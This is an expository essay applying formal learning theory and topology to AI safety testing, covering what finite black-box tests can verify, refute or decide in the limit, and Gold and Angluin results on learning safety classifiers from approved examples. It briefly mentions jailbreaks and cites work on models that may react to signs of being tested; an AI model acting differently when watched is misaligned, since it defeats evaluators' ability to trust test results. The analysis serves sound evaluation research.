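# What testing can and cannot establish about the safety of an AI model, however long it continues

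## What an evaluator observes and what it means to settle a question

In an AI safety evaluation, an evaluator gives an AI model a series of inputs, examines the outputs, and draws a conclusion about some danger the model may pose. Developers and regulators use these evaluations when they decide whether a system is safe to release. At any point the evaluator has run only finitely many tests, but the conclusion usually concerns everything the model could do, including on inputs nobody has tried. Many of the tools for judging how far the tests support the conclusion come from formal learning theory, a branch of mathematics and philosophy that studies how an inquirer can get from observations to correct beliefs. Most of the others come from statistics and computability theory, the study of what programs can and cannot compute.

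Most of the models discussed here are language models, which are programs that take in text, called the prompt, and produce text in reply. The reply depends on billions of numbers inside the program, called weights, which developers adjust during training on very large amounts of text. Many current models also work as agents, which means that software around the model lets it run code, search the web or edit files, and feeds the results back to it.

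A dangerous-capability test checks whether a model can do something that would help a person cause serious harm, such as breaking into a computer network. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) lists the parts of a capability evaluation. In the network example, these are a task (copy a secret file from a practice server), a prompt that describes it, a system under test, a human or machine judge that looks at the output, and a metric that turns the judgements into a score. The system under test includes the model's weights, settings, tools and budget of tokens (the word fragments in which language models read and write). All of these affect the result, so the result applies to that combination. A *failure* is a test result in which the model shows the dangerous ability or behaviour, so a model that gets hold of the file has failed, even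 though it completed the task.

### Capability and propensity

A capability is what a model can do under some way of prompting, training or equipping it. A propensity is what it tends to do in given circumstances. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) makes this distinction in nearly the same words. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) give the example of a system that assigns staff to tasks. Its skill at finding the most productive assignment is a capability, while a tendency to favour one gender or age group when assigning responsibilities is a propensity. That tendency makes the assignments worse even though the system could have produced the best ones.

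The two also need to be measured differently. In one test question, a model chooses between $10 for certain, $30 with a probability of one half, and $500 with a probability of one in a hundred. On average these pay $10, $15 and $5. Getting better at calculating these averages can only help the model. More caution helps a reckless model if it moves from the $500 gamble to the $30 one, but too much caution makes it take the certain $10, which pays less on average than the $30 gamble.

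How much a single result tells a safety evaluator depends on whether the question is about a capability or a tendency. If the model copies the secret file once, the evaluator knows it can. One biased staffing decision is weak evidence of a tendency, because a tendency is a matter of how often the model acts that way. Safety evaluators most want to establish a negative claim. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) contrasts mainstream AI research, which demonstrates what a system can do, with alignment research (work on making AI systems behave as intended), which has to demonstrate what a system cannot be made to do. "Cannot be made to" covers every prompt, tool and bit of extra training that somebody might try.

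### An unending list of tests

To see the most that testing could achieve, suppose that the model never changes and the evaluator has an infinite list of tests, $t_1, t_2, t_3, \ldots$. The evaluator runs them in order. Each result $x_n$ is 0 for a pass or 1 for a failure, and the sequence of results is the test record. After each result, the evaluator states a verdict $v_n$ based only on $x_1, \ldots, x_n$ and the evaluator's initial assumptions. This is black-box testing, in which the evaluator sees the model's inputs and outputs but not its weights or internal activity. The simplest question is whether the model fails any test on the list.

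Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026), in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, study the same arrangement with a limited number of tests instead of an unending list. They hold the model fixed, forbid retraining and internal inspection, and let a judge turn each raw output into a response such as pass or fail. They then ask when finitely many queries support a claim about a whole family of tasks. They call any such claim a capability, including a claim of good behaviour across prompts, so they use the word more broadly than it is used above.

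One list can cover every possible prompt. A prompt is a finite string of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so the evaluator can list all prompts of one token, then all prompts of two tokens, and so on. The list has no last entry, but every prompt has a definite place on it. That place may be a long way down. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{50}$ prompts of exactly ten tokens. Testing them all at a billion tests a second would take $10^{41}$ seconds, more than $10^{23}$ times the present age of the universe.

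This picture is generous because it assumes that the model stays the same, that every score is correct, and that the evaluator eventually runs every test on the list. Developers update their models, and an update can undo what earlier tests established. Judges also make mistakes. When the judge is a language model, Carro and colleagues advise against using one from the same family as the model under test, because such judges favour their own family's output. A smaller problem is that most language models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can give a pass on one run and a failure on the next. The list can account for this by including repeated runs of a prompt as separate tests.

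These idealizations are useful because they all favor the evaluator. An evaluator with perfect scores and unlimited time does at least as well as a real one with the same access to the model and the same assumptions. So if the ideal evaluator cannot settle a question, no real evaluator can settle it by that kind of testing. But a real evaluator may still be unable to settle a question that the ideal one can, as the figure of $10^{41}$ seconds suggests.

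### Right for good, without knowing it

*Formal Learning Theory* (2002), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, works through learning theory's standard example. An ornithologist wants to know whether all ravens are black and examines them one by one. A bold ornithologist sees that the first raven is black, concludes that all are, and keeps to this unless a raven of another colour turns up. If every raven is black, the bold ornithologist is right from the start. If some raven is not black, the ornithologist eventually meets it, switches to "not all ravens are black", and is right from then on. A sceptical ornithologist, who never goes beyond the evidence, does equally well if a raven of another colour appears, but never answers the question if all ravens are black.

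(Some white ravens might stay hidden for ever. The bold conclusion then still fits everything anyone observes, which is why the assumption that the evaluator runs every test on the list matters so much.)

In model testing, a failure corresponds to the white raven, and the bold ornithologist corresponds to an evaluator who says "no failure exists" until one appears. The table compares this policy with two others. Under all three, the evaluator says "a failure exists" once one has appeared, and never takes it back.

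| Verdict while every test so far is a pass | If the model never fails | If the first failure comes at test $k$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "No failure exists" | Right from the start | Wrong until test $k$, then right for good |
| "Undecided" | Never gives an answer | No answer until test $k$, then right for good |
| "A failure exists" | Wrong for ever | Right from the start |

Only the policy in the top row ends up right whether or not the model is safe, and it changes its verdict at most once. If the model is safe, the pessimist in the bottom row is wrong after every one of infinitely many tests, even though pessimism may look like the responsible choice.

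The bold evaluator can never be certain that the model will never fail. Suppose that after $n$ passes the evaluator announces such certainty. Another model could give the same $n$ results and then fail on test $n+1$. The evaluator would have had the same record for that model, made the same announcement, and been wrong. This argument holds for any $n$, so a billion passes provide no more certainty than ten. The encyclopedia borrows William James's phrase that "no bell tolls" when the inquirer has reached the truth.

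"Settling a question" can therefore mean two things. An evaluator settles it *by proof* if, at some test, the results so far rule out every possibility in which the verdict is wrong. The evaluator then knows the answer and can stop. An evaluator settles it *in the limit* if there is some number $N$ such that every verdict from $v_N$ onwards is the same and correct. $N$ differs from model to model, and the definition does not require that anyone can tell when testing has passed it. For a model whose first failure comes at test 4,000,001, the bold evaluator gives four million false verdicts and only correct ones after that. A question is *decidable in the limit* if some method settles it in the limit whatever the true answer is. Whether a model ever fails is decidable in the limit, and the answer "yes" can also be proved. Other properties of a model differ in whether they can be settled in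 these ways, depending on their logical form.

An old complaint about this standard, which the encyclopedia traces to the philosopher Wesley Salmon, is that it permits any behaviour in the short run. An evaluator who says "a failure exists" for the first trillion tests, regardless of the results, and only then adopts the bold policy also ends up right for good. The complaint is fair, and it matters more for safety because every false verdict of the bold evaluator calls an unsafe model safe, and the standard ignores how much harm an error does. Someone who has to decide about a release this week needs to know how strong the evidence is now. Kaur (2026) addresses that problem in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (red-teaming is testing in which people or programs attack a model to provoke failures). Kaur calculates the largest factor by which a result can shift belief under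 a fixed testing budget, and finds that a modest-sized benchmark with no failures is strong evidence of safety for common kinds of harm, but that no passive benchmark of feasible size is enough for sufficiently rare ones.

### What the evaluator takes for granted

The argument about the $n$ passes depends on the premise that the other model, which fails test $n+1$, is possible. An evaluator who has good reason to exclude that model can conclude more from the same passes. Background assumptions are what the evaluator takes for granted about which models or test records are possible, and every result about what testing can settle holds relative to some set of them.

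If a system accepts only a choice from a menu of 1,000 options and always responds to a given option in the same way, then passing a test on each one proves that no failure exists. Proof is also possible if the evaluator assumes that a model that fails at all will fail on some prompt of at most twenty tokens, but it would take some $10^{100}$ tests. Without any assumption of this sort, no number of passes can prove that no failure exists.

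How much an evaluator can learn from a single failure also depends on their assumptions. The encyclopedia takes an example from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, in which either all emeralds are green, or those examined before some time $t$ are green and the later ones are blue. If an evaluator similarly assumes that a model either passes every test or passes up to some point and fails every test after it, one failure implies that the model will fail all later tests. Without that assumption, one failure implies nothing about the next test.

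The assumption may be false. If a model fails only on prompts of twenty-one tokens or more, the evaluator with the twenty-token assumption will test all the shorter prompts, see no failures, and stop, wrongly declaring a proof. Something similar happens with arithmetic. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, report that language models scored near the maximum on additions of the lengths they had met in training, but their scores collapsed on longer ones. An evaluator could easily have taken for granted that a model that can add numbers of one length can also add longer ones.

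Ordinary practice relies on many such assumptions, mostly unstated. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that a benchmark score is an inference about capability rather than a measurement of it. Treating the average score as the model's ability assumes that its errors are random and cancel out, but question wording, sampling settings and surrounding context shift the results systematically. Wu and colleagues reach a related conclusion mathematically. They show that finite black-box testing cannot in general certify a claim about every case in a large family of tasks without some explicit structure that connects the model to the tasks. That structure is a background assumption used to extend the results from tests the model passed to untested cases, so the evaluator has to justify it with something other than those results.

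### From Putnam and Gold to AI evaluation

The idea of letting a procedure take back its answers comes from mathematical logic. An ordinary decision procedure is a program that prints "yes" or "no" and stops. Putnam (1965), in *Trial and Error Predicates and the Solution to a Problem of Mostowski*, loosened this definition in two ways. The program may change its answer any finite number of times, and nobody needs to be able to tell whether it has finished. Putnam acknowledged that, even when the program has printed the right answer, "we are never sure that we have the correct answer".

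Under the looser standard, a procedure can settle some questions that no ordinary program can decide. Alan Turing's 1936 work implies that no program can tell, for every program, whether that program will ever halt. A procedure of Putnam's kind prints "never halts", runs the program, and changes the answer to "halts" if the program does. The bold evaluator works the same way, but watches for a failure instead of a halt. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$*, apply the same logic to software security. One working exploit (a program that makes a system do what it must never do) proves that a system is unsafe, but no finite list of passed tests guarantees that no exploit exists.

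E. Mark Gold's paper on the same notion comes just before Putnam's in the March 1965 issue of *The Journal of Symbolic Logic*. Two years later Gold applied it to language learning, where a learner receives sentences one at a time and guesses after each one which language they come from. Philosophers including Clark Glymour and Kevin Kelly developed the approach into a general theory of scientific method, while computer scientists continued to work on Gold's version. *Language Generation in the Limit* (2024) adapted it to programs that produce sentences instead of identifying the language, and *Safe Language Generation in the Limit* (2026) proved that adding a safety requirement makes the task fundamentally harder.

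Research on AI evaluation took up these questions in 2026, though not always in Gold's terms. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, asked what finite behaviour can reveal about a model's alignment if the model may react to signs of a test. Barman and colleagues discuss learning in the limit by name, and reject it as an answer to a puzzle of Saul Kripke's. In the puzzle, someone has never added a number as large as 57. All their past sums fit addition, but they fit "quus" equally well, an operation that matches addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. The past sums don't justify continuing with addition rather than quus, and Barman and colleagues argue that a guarantee about the limit does not change this.

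They are right about that, and learning theorists concede the same point about predicting the colour of the next raven. The guarantee applies to the whole sequence of verdicts and gives no reason to believe any particular one. An evaluator who works through the sums in order will eventually reach one that includes 57, and if the machine computes quus, the evaluator will then withdraw the verdict "no failure exists". If the machine really adds, the evaluator will never have to withdraw that verdict, but will still go on testing.

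## Which safety properties a growing test record can settle

Whether a model ever fails is one of the easier questions to ask about an unending list of tests. Suppose a developer has found two jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training) and wants to know whether there are any others. Or suppose failures keep turning up, and an evaluator wants to know whether they will ever stop. Some method is guaranteed to end up right about whether there are exactly two jailbreaks, but no method is guaranteed to end up right about whether the failures stop, even with perfect scoring and unlimited time. This difference comes from the logical form of the two claims, not from anything specific to AI, and a little topology (the branch of mathematics that studies limits and boundaries) is enough to explain it.

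### Claims as sets of records

Suppose the model is fixed, and each prompt appears on the list once and always gets the same result. A complete record is an infinite sequence of 0s (passes) and 1s (failures), and a claim about the results corresponds to the set of complete records on which it is true. The set for "no prompt causes a failure" contains only 0000…, and the set for "some prompt causes a failure" contains every other sequence.

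After four tests, the evaluator might have the finite record 0010. The notation [0010] means the set of all complete records that begin with 0010. The finite record proves a claim if the claim is true for every member of [0010], and disproves it if the claim is false for every member. If the evaluator has background assumptions, only the complete records that fit them count.

A set of records is *open* if every member has some finite beginning $s$ such that all of $[s]$ lies inside the set. A set is *closed* if the records outside it form an open set. A claim is *verifiable* if, whenever it is true, some finite beginning of the record proves it. This matches the definition of an open set, so the verifiable claims are the open ones. A claim is *refutable* if, whenever it is false, some finite beginning of the record disproves it. This means the records that make the claim false form an open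 set, so the refutable claims are the closed ones.

Schulte and Juhl (1996), in *Epistemology, Reliable Inquiry and Topology*, reach the same result through limit points. A limit point of a claim is a complete record with no finite beginning that disproves the claim, and a set is closed if it contains all its limit points. The all-pass record is a limit point of "some prompt causes a failure", because a failure may still come after any number of passes. But the claim is false on that record, so the set of records on which it is true isn't closed, and the claim isn't refutable. Schulte and Juhl find the same structure in a second-century argument by Sextus Empiricus, that anyone who reviews only some cases may miss the one that contradicts the rule.

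Verifiable claims also combine the way open sets do, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows. "At least one of these claims is true" is verifiable if each claim is, even when there are infinitely many, because one proof is enough. "All of these claims are true" is verifiable for a finite number of verifiable claims, since the evaluator can wait for the last proof. With infinitely many claims, there may be no last proof. The evaluator can verify "the model passes test $n$" for any particular $n$ by running that test, but can't verify that the model passes every one of infinitely many tests. "The model is safe" is usually a claim of this second kind.

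Some claims are both open and closed, such as "the model passes the first thousand tests", and testing is sure to eventually prove or disprove them. Schulte and Juhl point out that if each test has only finitely many possible results, then for every such claim there is a number $N$ such that the first $N$ results always settle it. Suppose there were no such $N$. Then for every $n$, some record of length $n$ would leave the claim undecided. These undecided records form an infinite tree in which each record can be extended by one test in only finitely many ways, so the tree must contain an infinite path. Along that path the evaluator would never prove or disprove the claim, which contradicts the assumption that testing is sure to do so. So, without background assumptions, testing is sure to prove or disprove only claims about the first $N$ results, for some $N$.

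(Background assumptions can remove the deadline. An evaluator who knows that the model fails somewhere is sure to find out whether the first failure comes at an even-numbered test, but can't say by when.)

### Six claims about failures

The table classifies six claims an evaluator might care about. "Countable" means that the sets can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, even if the list never ends.

| Claim | Form | What testing can do |
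| --- | --- | --- |
| Some prompt causes a failure | Open | Verify it |
| No prompt causes a failure | Closed | Refute it |
| Exactly two prompts do | Overlap of an open set and a closed set | Decide it in the limit |
| Only finitely many do | Countable union of closed sets | Verify it in the limit only |
| Infinitely many do | Countable intersection of open sets | Refute it in the limit only |
| The share of failing prompts tends to zero | Countable intersection of countable unions of closed sets | Neither verify nor refute it, even in the limit |

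The claim "exactly two prompts cause a failure" combines "at least two do", which is verifiable, with "at most two do", which is refutable, but is itself neither verifiable nor refutable. If the model never fails, the claim is false, but no finite record disproves it, because two failures may still occur. If exactly two prompts cause a failure, the claim is true, but no finite record proves it, because a third may still be found. In *Topology of Science*, Kelly calls the first situation, a false claim that no evidence will ever refute, "Popper's problem", and the second, a true claim that no evidence will ever verify, "Hume's problem". Karl Popper held that a scientific claim must be falsifiable. In one sense this claim always is, since after any record a few more failures would disprove it, but those failures may never occur even if the claim is false.

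An evaluator can still decide the claim in the limit by answering "no" until the second failure, "yes" after it, and "no" permanently if a third failure occurs. The verdict changes at most twice.

According to a theorem in Kevin Kelly's 1996 book *The Logic of Reliable Inquiry*, a yes-or-no question is decidable in the limit exactly when each answer is a countable union of refutable claims. This means that "yes" must be equivalent to "$R_1$ or $R_2$ or $R_3$ or …", where each $R_i$ is refutable, and "no" must be equivalent to another list of the same kind.

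Suppose first that the two lists exist. The evaluator merges them by taking a claim from each in turn. After every test, the evaluator finds the first claim on the merged list that the record hasn't yet disproved, and gives the answer whose list it came from. Since one of the two answers is true, some claim on the merged list is true. Let claim $m$ be the first true one. All the claims before it are false and refutable, so the record eventually disproves them all. From then on, the evaluator stops at claim $m$ and gives the right answer.

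Now suppose some method decides the question in the limit. For each $N$, let $R_N$ be the claim that the method outputs "yes" after every test from $N$ onwards. $R_N$ is refutable, because if it is false, the method outputs something else after one of those tests, and the record up to that test disproves $R_N$. The right answer is "yes" exactly when the method settles on "yes", meaning that some $R_N$ is true. So "yes" is a countable union of refutable claims, and by the same argument, so is "no".

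Baltag, Gierasimczuk and Smets (2016), in *On the Solvability of Inductive Problems*, extend Kelly's result to any countable set of possible observations. They require each answer to be a countable union of sets, each the overlap of an open set and a closed one, like "exactly two". For pass/fail records this condition is equivalent to Kelly's, because every open set of records is a countable union of closed sets. Alexander (2014), in *Guessing, Mind-changing, and the Second Ambiguous Class*, traces an equivalent theorem to a dissertation by Wadge, who proved it with infinite games and called such sets "guessable".

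### Why no method can tell whether the failures stop

"Only finitely many prompts cause a failure" meets half of Kelly's condition. It amounts to "none do, or at most one does, or at most two do, and so on", and each of these claims is refutable. That is enough to make it verifiable in the limit, which means that some method settles on "finitely many" exactly when this is true. The method says "finitely many" after each pass and "infinitely many" after each failure. If the failures stop, the method says "finitely many" for ever after the last one. If they never stop, it keeps returning to "infinitely many" and doesn't settle on "finitely many". (It may not settle on "infinitely many" either, since there may be passes between the failures.)

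Could a cleverer method settle on the right answer in both cases? For any method, imagine an adversary who sees each verdict before choosing the next test result. The adversary gives passes until the verdict is "finitely many", then gives one failure, and repeats this forever.

If the method never outputs "finitely many" again after some point, the adversary adds no more failures. The record then contains only finitely many failures, and the method never again outputs the right answer. If the method instead keeps returning to "finitely many", the adversary adds infinitely many failures, and the method never settles on the right answer. So for every method, there is some record on which it fails to settle on the right answer.

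Schulte and Juhl tell this story with a demon who hands out new elementary particles to physicists trying to learn whether there are only finitely many kinds. If the adversary instead waits for any verdict other than "infinitely many", the same steps show that no method settles on "infinitely many" exactly when that is the truth. So "infinitely many" is not verifiable in the limit or, equivalently, "only finitely many" is not refutable in the limit.

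Requiring more passes doesn't help. Suppose an evaluator declares the failures over after 1,000 passes in a row, and doubles the required number after each new failure. Against the adversary, the tenth failure comes at test 1,023,010. The evaluator then waits for 1,024,000 passes and declares the failures over again, and the eleventh failure comes on the next test.

The adversary reacts to the evaluator, but the proof also applies to a model that stays the same throughout testing, because it only needs the adversary's record to exist. A method fixes its verdict on every finite record in advance, so anyone who knows the method can work out the adversary's record before testing starts. If the method is a computer program, some fixed program produces that record. Given the $n$th prompt on the list, it recomputes the first $n-1$ results and verdicts from scratch and then passes or fails as the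 adversary would. I wouldn't expect such a model to arise by accident, but a guarantee that covers every possible record has to cover this one.

The patient evaluator's record has infinitely many failures, but they become so rare that their share of all tests tends to zero. An evaluator might accept that. The share tends to zero if, for every threshold such as one in a million, the share of failures among the tests so far eventually drops below the threshold and stays there. Whether this happens is harder to settle than whether the failures stop.

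Suppose a method settles on "yes" exactly when the share tends to zero. The adversary makes every second test fail until the method outputs something other than "yes", then every third test until it does so again, then every fourth, and so on. Each stage ends, because if one test in $k$ kept failing forever, the share would tend to $1/k$ and the method couldn't stay with "yes". The failure rate therefore falls from stage to stage and the share tends to zero, but the method outputs something other than "yes" infinitely often. So the claim isn't verifiable in the limit.

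It isn't refutable in the limit either. Suppose some method settled on "no" exactly when the share of failures does not tend to zero. This time the adversary gives passes until the method outputs something other than "no", then gives failures until half of all results so far are failures, and repeats. Endless passes would take the share to zero, so the method must eventually output something other than "no" during each run of passes. The share therefore keeps returning to one half and doesn't tend to zero, yet the method never settles on "no".

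Another drawback of the share is that it depends on the order of the list. If infinitely many prompts fail and infinitely many pass, the evaluator can make the share tend to any value from 0 to 1 by reordering them. The other five claims in the table do not depend on the order.

### Assumptions that make the question solvable

The encyclopedia's entry, written by Oliver Schulte, has an example that looks just as hopeless but is solvable. Either all but finitely many swans are white, or all but finitely many are black, and an ornithologist wants to know which. Seeing 100 white swans and 50 black ones disproves neither hypothesis, because either group could be the exceptions. An ornithologist who keeps a hypothesis until the evidence disproves it will keep the initial one for ever, even if it is false. A rule that does work is to switch whenever more than 70% of the swans seen so far have the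 other colour. The exceptions eventually run out, and the share of swans with the more common colour then grows until the rule settles on the right answer.

The difference comes from assuming that one of the two hypotheses is true. The matching assumption in testing is that either only finitely many prompts fail or only finitely many pass. "Infinitely many prompts fail" is then equivalent to "none pass, or at most one passes, or at most two pass, and so on". That is a union of refutable claims, so both answers now meet Kelly's condition. The assumption also rules out the adversary's record, which has infinitely many passes and infinitely many failures. The evaluator doesn't need the 70% rule and can go by the latest result, because from some point on the record must contain only passes or only failures.

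Language models have done well on additions of familiar lengths and badly on longer ones, so an evaluator who tests a model on increasingly long sums might assume that it will get every sum wrong beyond some length. That assumption would be false if the model kept getting an occasional long sum right forever, but no finite test record could show this.

Schulte and Juhl give a similar example for shares. If a coin's share of heads tends either to 1/4 or to 3/4, we can settle which by always guessing the value closer to the share so far. The same method works for any finite number of candidate values. So an evaluator who somehow knew that the share of failures tends either to zero or to one in a hundred could find out which.

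Another option is to ask a narrower question. *Topological Semantics for Common Inductive Knowledge* (Namachivayam, 2026) considers a lender who keeps checking whether a borrower's account holds enough collateral. The lender can't decide in the limit whether the account will eventually hold enough for good, which is the same question as whether failures stop. But for any fixed number $k$, the lender can decide whether the account falls short at most $k$ times and then holds enough for good. This takes at most $2k+1$ changes of verdict, two for each of the first $k$ shortfalls and one more if there is another.

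For an evaluator, a shortfall would be an unbroken run of failures. Take $k = 2$ and suppose a model has one bad run and then recovers for good. An evaluator who is willing to change verdict five times will settle on the truth about this model and can infer that its failures have stopped. But a model with three bad runs may also recover for good. The evaluator will then correctly keep answering "no" to the narrower question and get no answer to the original one.

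### Counting changes of verdict

A limit on changes of verdict makes sense in practice too, because developers and regulators act on verdicts and can't easily undo what they have done. An evaluator who starts from "no" can decide a claim in the limit with at most $n$ changes exactly when there are $n$ verifiable claims $U_1, \ldots, U_n$, each implied by the next, such that the original claim is true exactly when an odd number of them are true. For "exactly two prompts fail", $U_1$ is "at least two fail" and $U_2$ is "at least three fail".

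If such claims exist, the evaluator counts how many of them the record has proved so far and says "yes" when the number is odd. The count never decreases and never exceeds $n$, so the verdict changes at most $n$ times. Conversely, given a method that changes its verdict at most $n$ times, let $U_k$ be the claim that it does so at least $k$ times. If $U_k$ is true, a finite record proves it. If the method starts from "no", it ends on "yes" exactly when it makes an odd number of changes.

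Alexander proves a more general version that also covers questions where nobody can name the number of changes in advance. Schulte (2001), in *The Logic of Reliable and Efficient Inquiry*, describes one such question, due to Kelly, about emeralds that may turn from green to blue and back. In terms of tests, the assumption is that if the first failure comes at test $t$, the results switch between passing and failing at most $t$ more times. An evaluator can settle whether the failures stop by going by the latest result. No fixed number of changes is enough for every record, because the first failure may come arbitrarily late. Once it has come, the evaluator knows the maximum number of changes that can follow.

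Limiting changes of verdict also addresses the complaint that convergence in the limit permits any verdict today. On the question of whether the model ever fails, the bold evaluator, who says "no failure exists" until one appears, changes verdict at most once. An evaluator who says "a failure exists" after a run of passes may need two changes. If the passes continue, this evaluator must eventually switch to "no failure exists" or be wrong forever about a safe model. If a failure then appears, the evaluator must switch back. So an evaluator who wants to be right in the limit with at most one change can only say "no failure exists" or "undecided" while the record is clean, and therefore can't say "a failure exists" for the first trillion tests regardless of the results.

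Schulte adds speed as an aim. A method is fast if no other method that is sure to be right in the limit settles on its final answer at least as early on every record and earlier on some. An evaluator who says "undecided" for the first hundred tests isn't fast, because the bold evaluator is right about a safe model a hundred tests sooner and is never later. Schulte proves that, in the version of Goodman's puzzle where emeralds may turn blue at any time, predicting green until a blue emerald appears is the only method that meets both aims. By the same argument, only the bold evaluator meets both aims here.

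Some changes of verdict are worse than others, and the encyclopedia describes work by Konstantin Genin and Kelly that counts only changes from a true verdict to a false one. The bold evaluator never makes such a change. An evaluator who starts with "a failure exists" may have to, because if an unsafe model passes enough tests, this evaluator switches from the true verdict to the false one and switches back only when the model fails a test.

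The reasoning extends to questions with more than two answers. Suppose the evaluator assumes that at most five prompts fail and wants to know how many do. An evaluator who always gives the number of failures seen so far changes the answer at most five times. One who says "one" on a clean record may need six changes, because passes can continue until the evaluator switches to "none", and then five failures can come, each followed by enough passes to force a new verdict. The encyclopedia gives a general procedure for finding the best answer. The evaluator strikes out every answer that some finite record could prove, then every answer that a finite record could prove given that the struck-out ones are false, and so on. Here "five" is struck out first, then "four", and so on down to "none". Among the answers that fit the record, the evaluator gives the one that would be struck out last.

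This only partly answers the complaint. It narrows what an evaluator may say today, but the recommended verdict is the same after three passes as after three million, and a count of changes still leaves out probability and harm. A regulator could accept all of this and still have good reason to keep the model off the market.

### Real prompts are finite in number

The infinite list is an idealization, because every model has a maximum prompt length. With 100,000 possible tokens in each of 1,000 positions, there are $(10^5)^{1000} = 10^{5000}$ prompts of full length, and the shorter ones add almost nothing to the total. If each prompt always gets the same result, the record is complete once it covers every prompt, and the evaluator can then use it to answer every question in the table. "Only finitely many prompts fail" is true without any testing, because there are only finitely many prompts.

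Testing every prompt would take too long for the finiteness of the list to matter in practice. Even at a billion tests a second, the evaluator would need about $10^{4991}$ seconds to finish, and until then is in the same position as with an infinite list. Treating the list as finite makes both "some prompt fails" and "no prompt fails" decidable, which obscures a practical difference between them. An evaluator might prove the first in an afternoon but has no hope of proving the second by testing alone.

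The objection is stronger against the claims about infinitely many failures, since no real model has infinitely many prompts to fail on. But the adversary's argument has a finite version. An evaluator who declares the failures over after every 1,000 passes in a row could be wrong about $10^{4997}$ times before the list ends. Testing can also continue after every prompt has been used, because prompts can be run again, though for repeated runs it is more natural to ask about the probability of a failure.

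Taking the finite number of prompts literally also leads to worse advice. Schulte proves that an evaluator can be sure of reaching the right answer without ever changing a verdict exactly when the evidence is sure to prove the right answer eventually. The evaluator does this by saying "undecided" until the proof arrives. This is sensible for a system with a menu of 1,000 options, because the evaluator can run all 1,000 tests and then give a verdict. With $10^{5000}$ prompts, an evaluator who cared only about avoiding changes of verdict would say "undecided" after every test that anyone will ever run. Treating the list as infinite rules this policy out, because an evaluator who aims to be right in the limit must eventually settle on the right answer.

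## Learning from examples which outputs are unacceptable

It is harder to judge whether a written answer is safe than whether a model has copied a secret file. Under the labelling rules in *AfriGuard* (2026), a project on safe refusals in African languages, a reply is unsafe if it refuses and then gives the harmful help anyway, and it gets no credit if it is harmless only because it is incoherent or in the wrong language. No set of rules covers every such case, so developers train safety classifiers (programs that sort outputs into acceptable and unacceptable) on examples that people have judged. An evaluator who relies on a classifier needs it to sort outputs correctly. Whether even an endless supply of examples can guarantee this depends largely on whether they include unacceptable outputs.

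### Gold's model

Gold's 1967 paper treats a language as just a set of strings, so its model of learning applies to any set of outputs. An adversary secretly picks a set $K$ from a class of candidates that the learner knows. The adversary then lists the members of $K$ one at a time, in any order and with any repetitions, leaving none out. After each string, the learner guesses which candidate is $K$. The learner *identifies* the class if, for every candidate and every such list, the guesses eventually become correct and stop changing. This definition applies the standard of being right in the limit to a choice among many answers.

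When this setup is applied to safety, the strings are a model's outputs, $K$ contains the acceptable ones, and the list contains outputs that people have approved. No unacceptable output appears on the list, and nobody tells the learner whether a guess is right.

No set is hard to learn in itself, however complicated, because if it is the only candidate in the class, the learner can name it without looking at any examples. Johnson (2004), in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science*, corrects several writers who took Gold to have shown that complicated grammar makes a language unlearnable. Even a class with infinitely many candidates can be learned if no two of them share a string, because the first example then identifies the right one.

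Learning from a list of approved outputs becomes difficult when one candidate set contains another. Some approved output will eventually fall outside a guess that is too narrow, but every approved output fits a guess that is too broad, so the learner never has a reason to change it.

When all the candidates are finite sets, the learner can avoid this by guessing the set of outputs seen so far. That guess is never too broad, and it stays correct once every member of $K$ has appeared. But no learner can identify a class that contains every finite set and at least one infinite set. To see why, number the members of the infinite set 1, 2, 3 and so on, and suppose some learner does identify the class.

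The adversary keeps listing 1 until the learner guesses {1}. The learner must do so eventually, because $K$ may be {1}. The adversary then keeps listing 2 until the learner guesses {1, 2}, then 3 until the learner guesses {1, 2, 3}, and so on. Every number eventually appears, so this is a valid list of the infinite set. But the learner guesses infinitely many different finite sets, so it never settles on the infinite one, which contradicts the assumption.

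Johnson stresses that this argument covers every learner, including those with built-in biases or clever strategies. For example, a learner might switch to a narrower guess whenever 1,000 examples go by without one that needs the broader guess. To defeat this learner, the adversary only has to take its rule into account when making the list.

### Angluin's condition

In 1980, Dana Angluin proved that a learner can identify a countable class from approved examples alone exactly when every candidate in the class has a *tell-tale*. A tell-tale for a candidate $L$ is a finite set of strings from $L$ such that no candidate containing all of them lies strictly inside $L$. Once these strings have appeared, the learner can guess $L$ without risk of guessing too broadly.

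Suppose first that they all do, and number the candidates $L_1, L_2, L_3, \ldots$. After each example, the learner guesses the first candidate that contains everything seen so far and whose whole tell-tale has appeared. Let $L_z$ be the first candidate equal to $K$, and consider any earlier one. If it lacks some member of $K$, that member eventually appears and rules it out. If it contains all of $K$ and something more, its tell-tale can never appear in full, because $K$ would then contain the tell-tale and lie strictly inside the candidate. So the learner eventually passes over every earlier candidate and settles on $L_z$. (If the learner is a computer program, it also needs a way to compute the tell-tales.)

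Suppose some candidate $L$ has no tell-tale. Then whatever finite part of $L$ the adversary has listed also fits some smaller candidate inside $L$. The adversary lists members of that smaller candidate until the learner guesses it, then adds the next member of $L$ and repeats the process with another smaller candidate that fits. If this continues forever, the adversary lists all of $L$, and the learner guesses wrong infinitely often. In Gold's example, the infinite set has no tell-tale because every finite part of it is itself a candidate.

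The multiples of 1, the multiples of 2, the multiples of 3, and so on form a class that meets the condition. The number 6 alone is a tell-tale for the multiples of 6, since any candidate that contains 6 contains every multiple of 6. The learner only has to guess the multiples of the smallest number it has seen so far.

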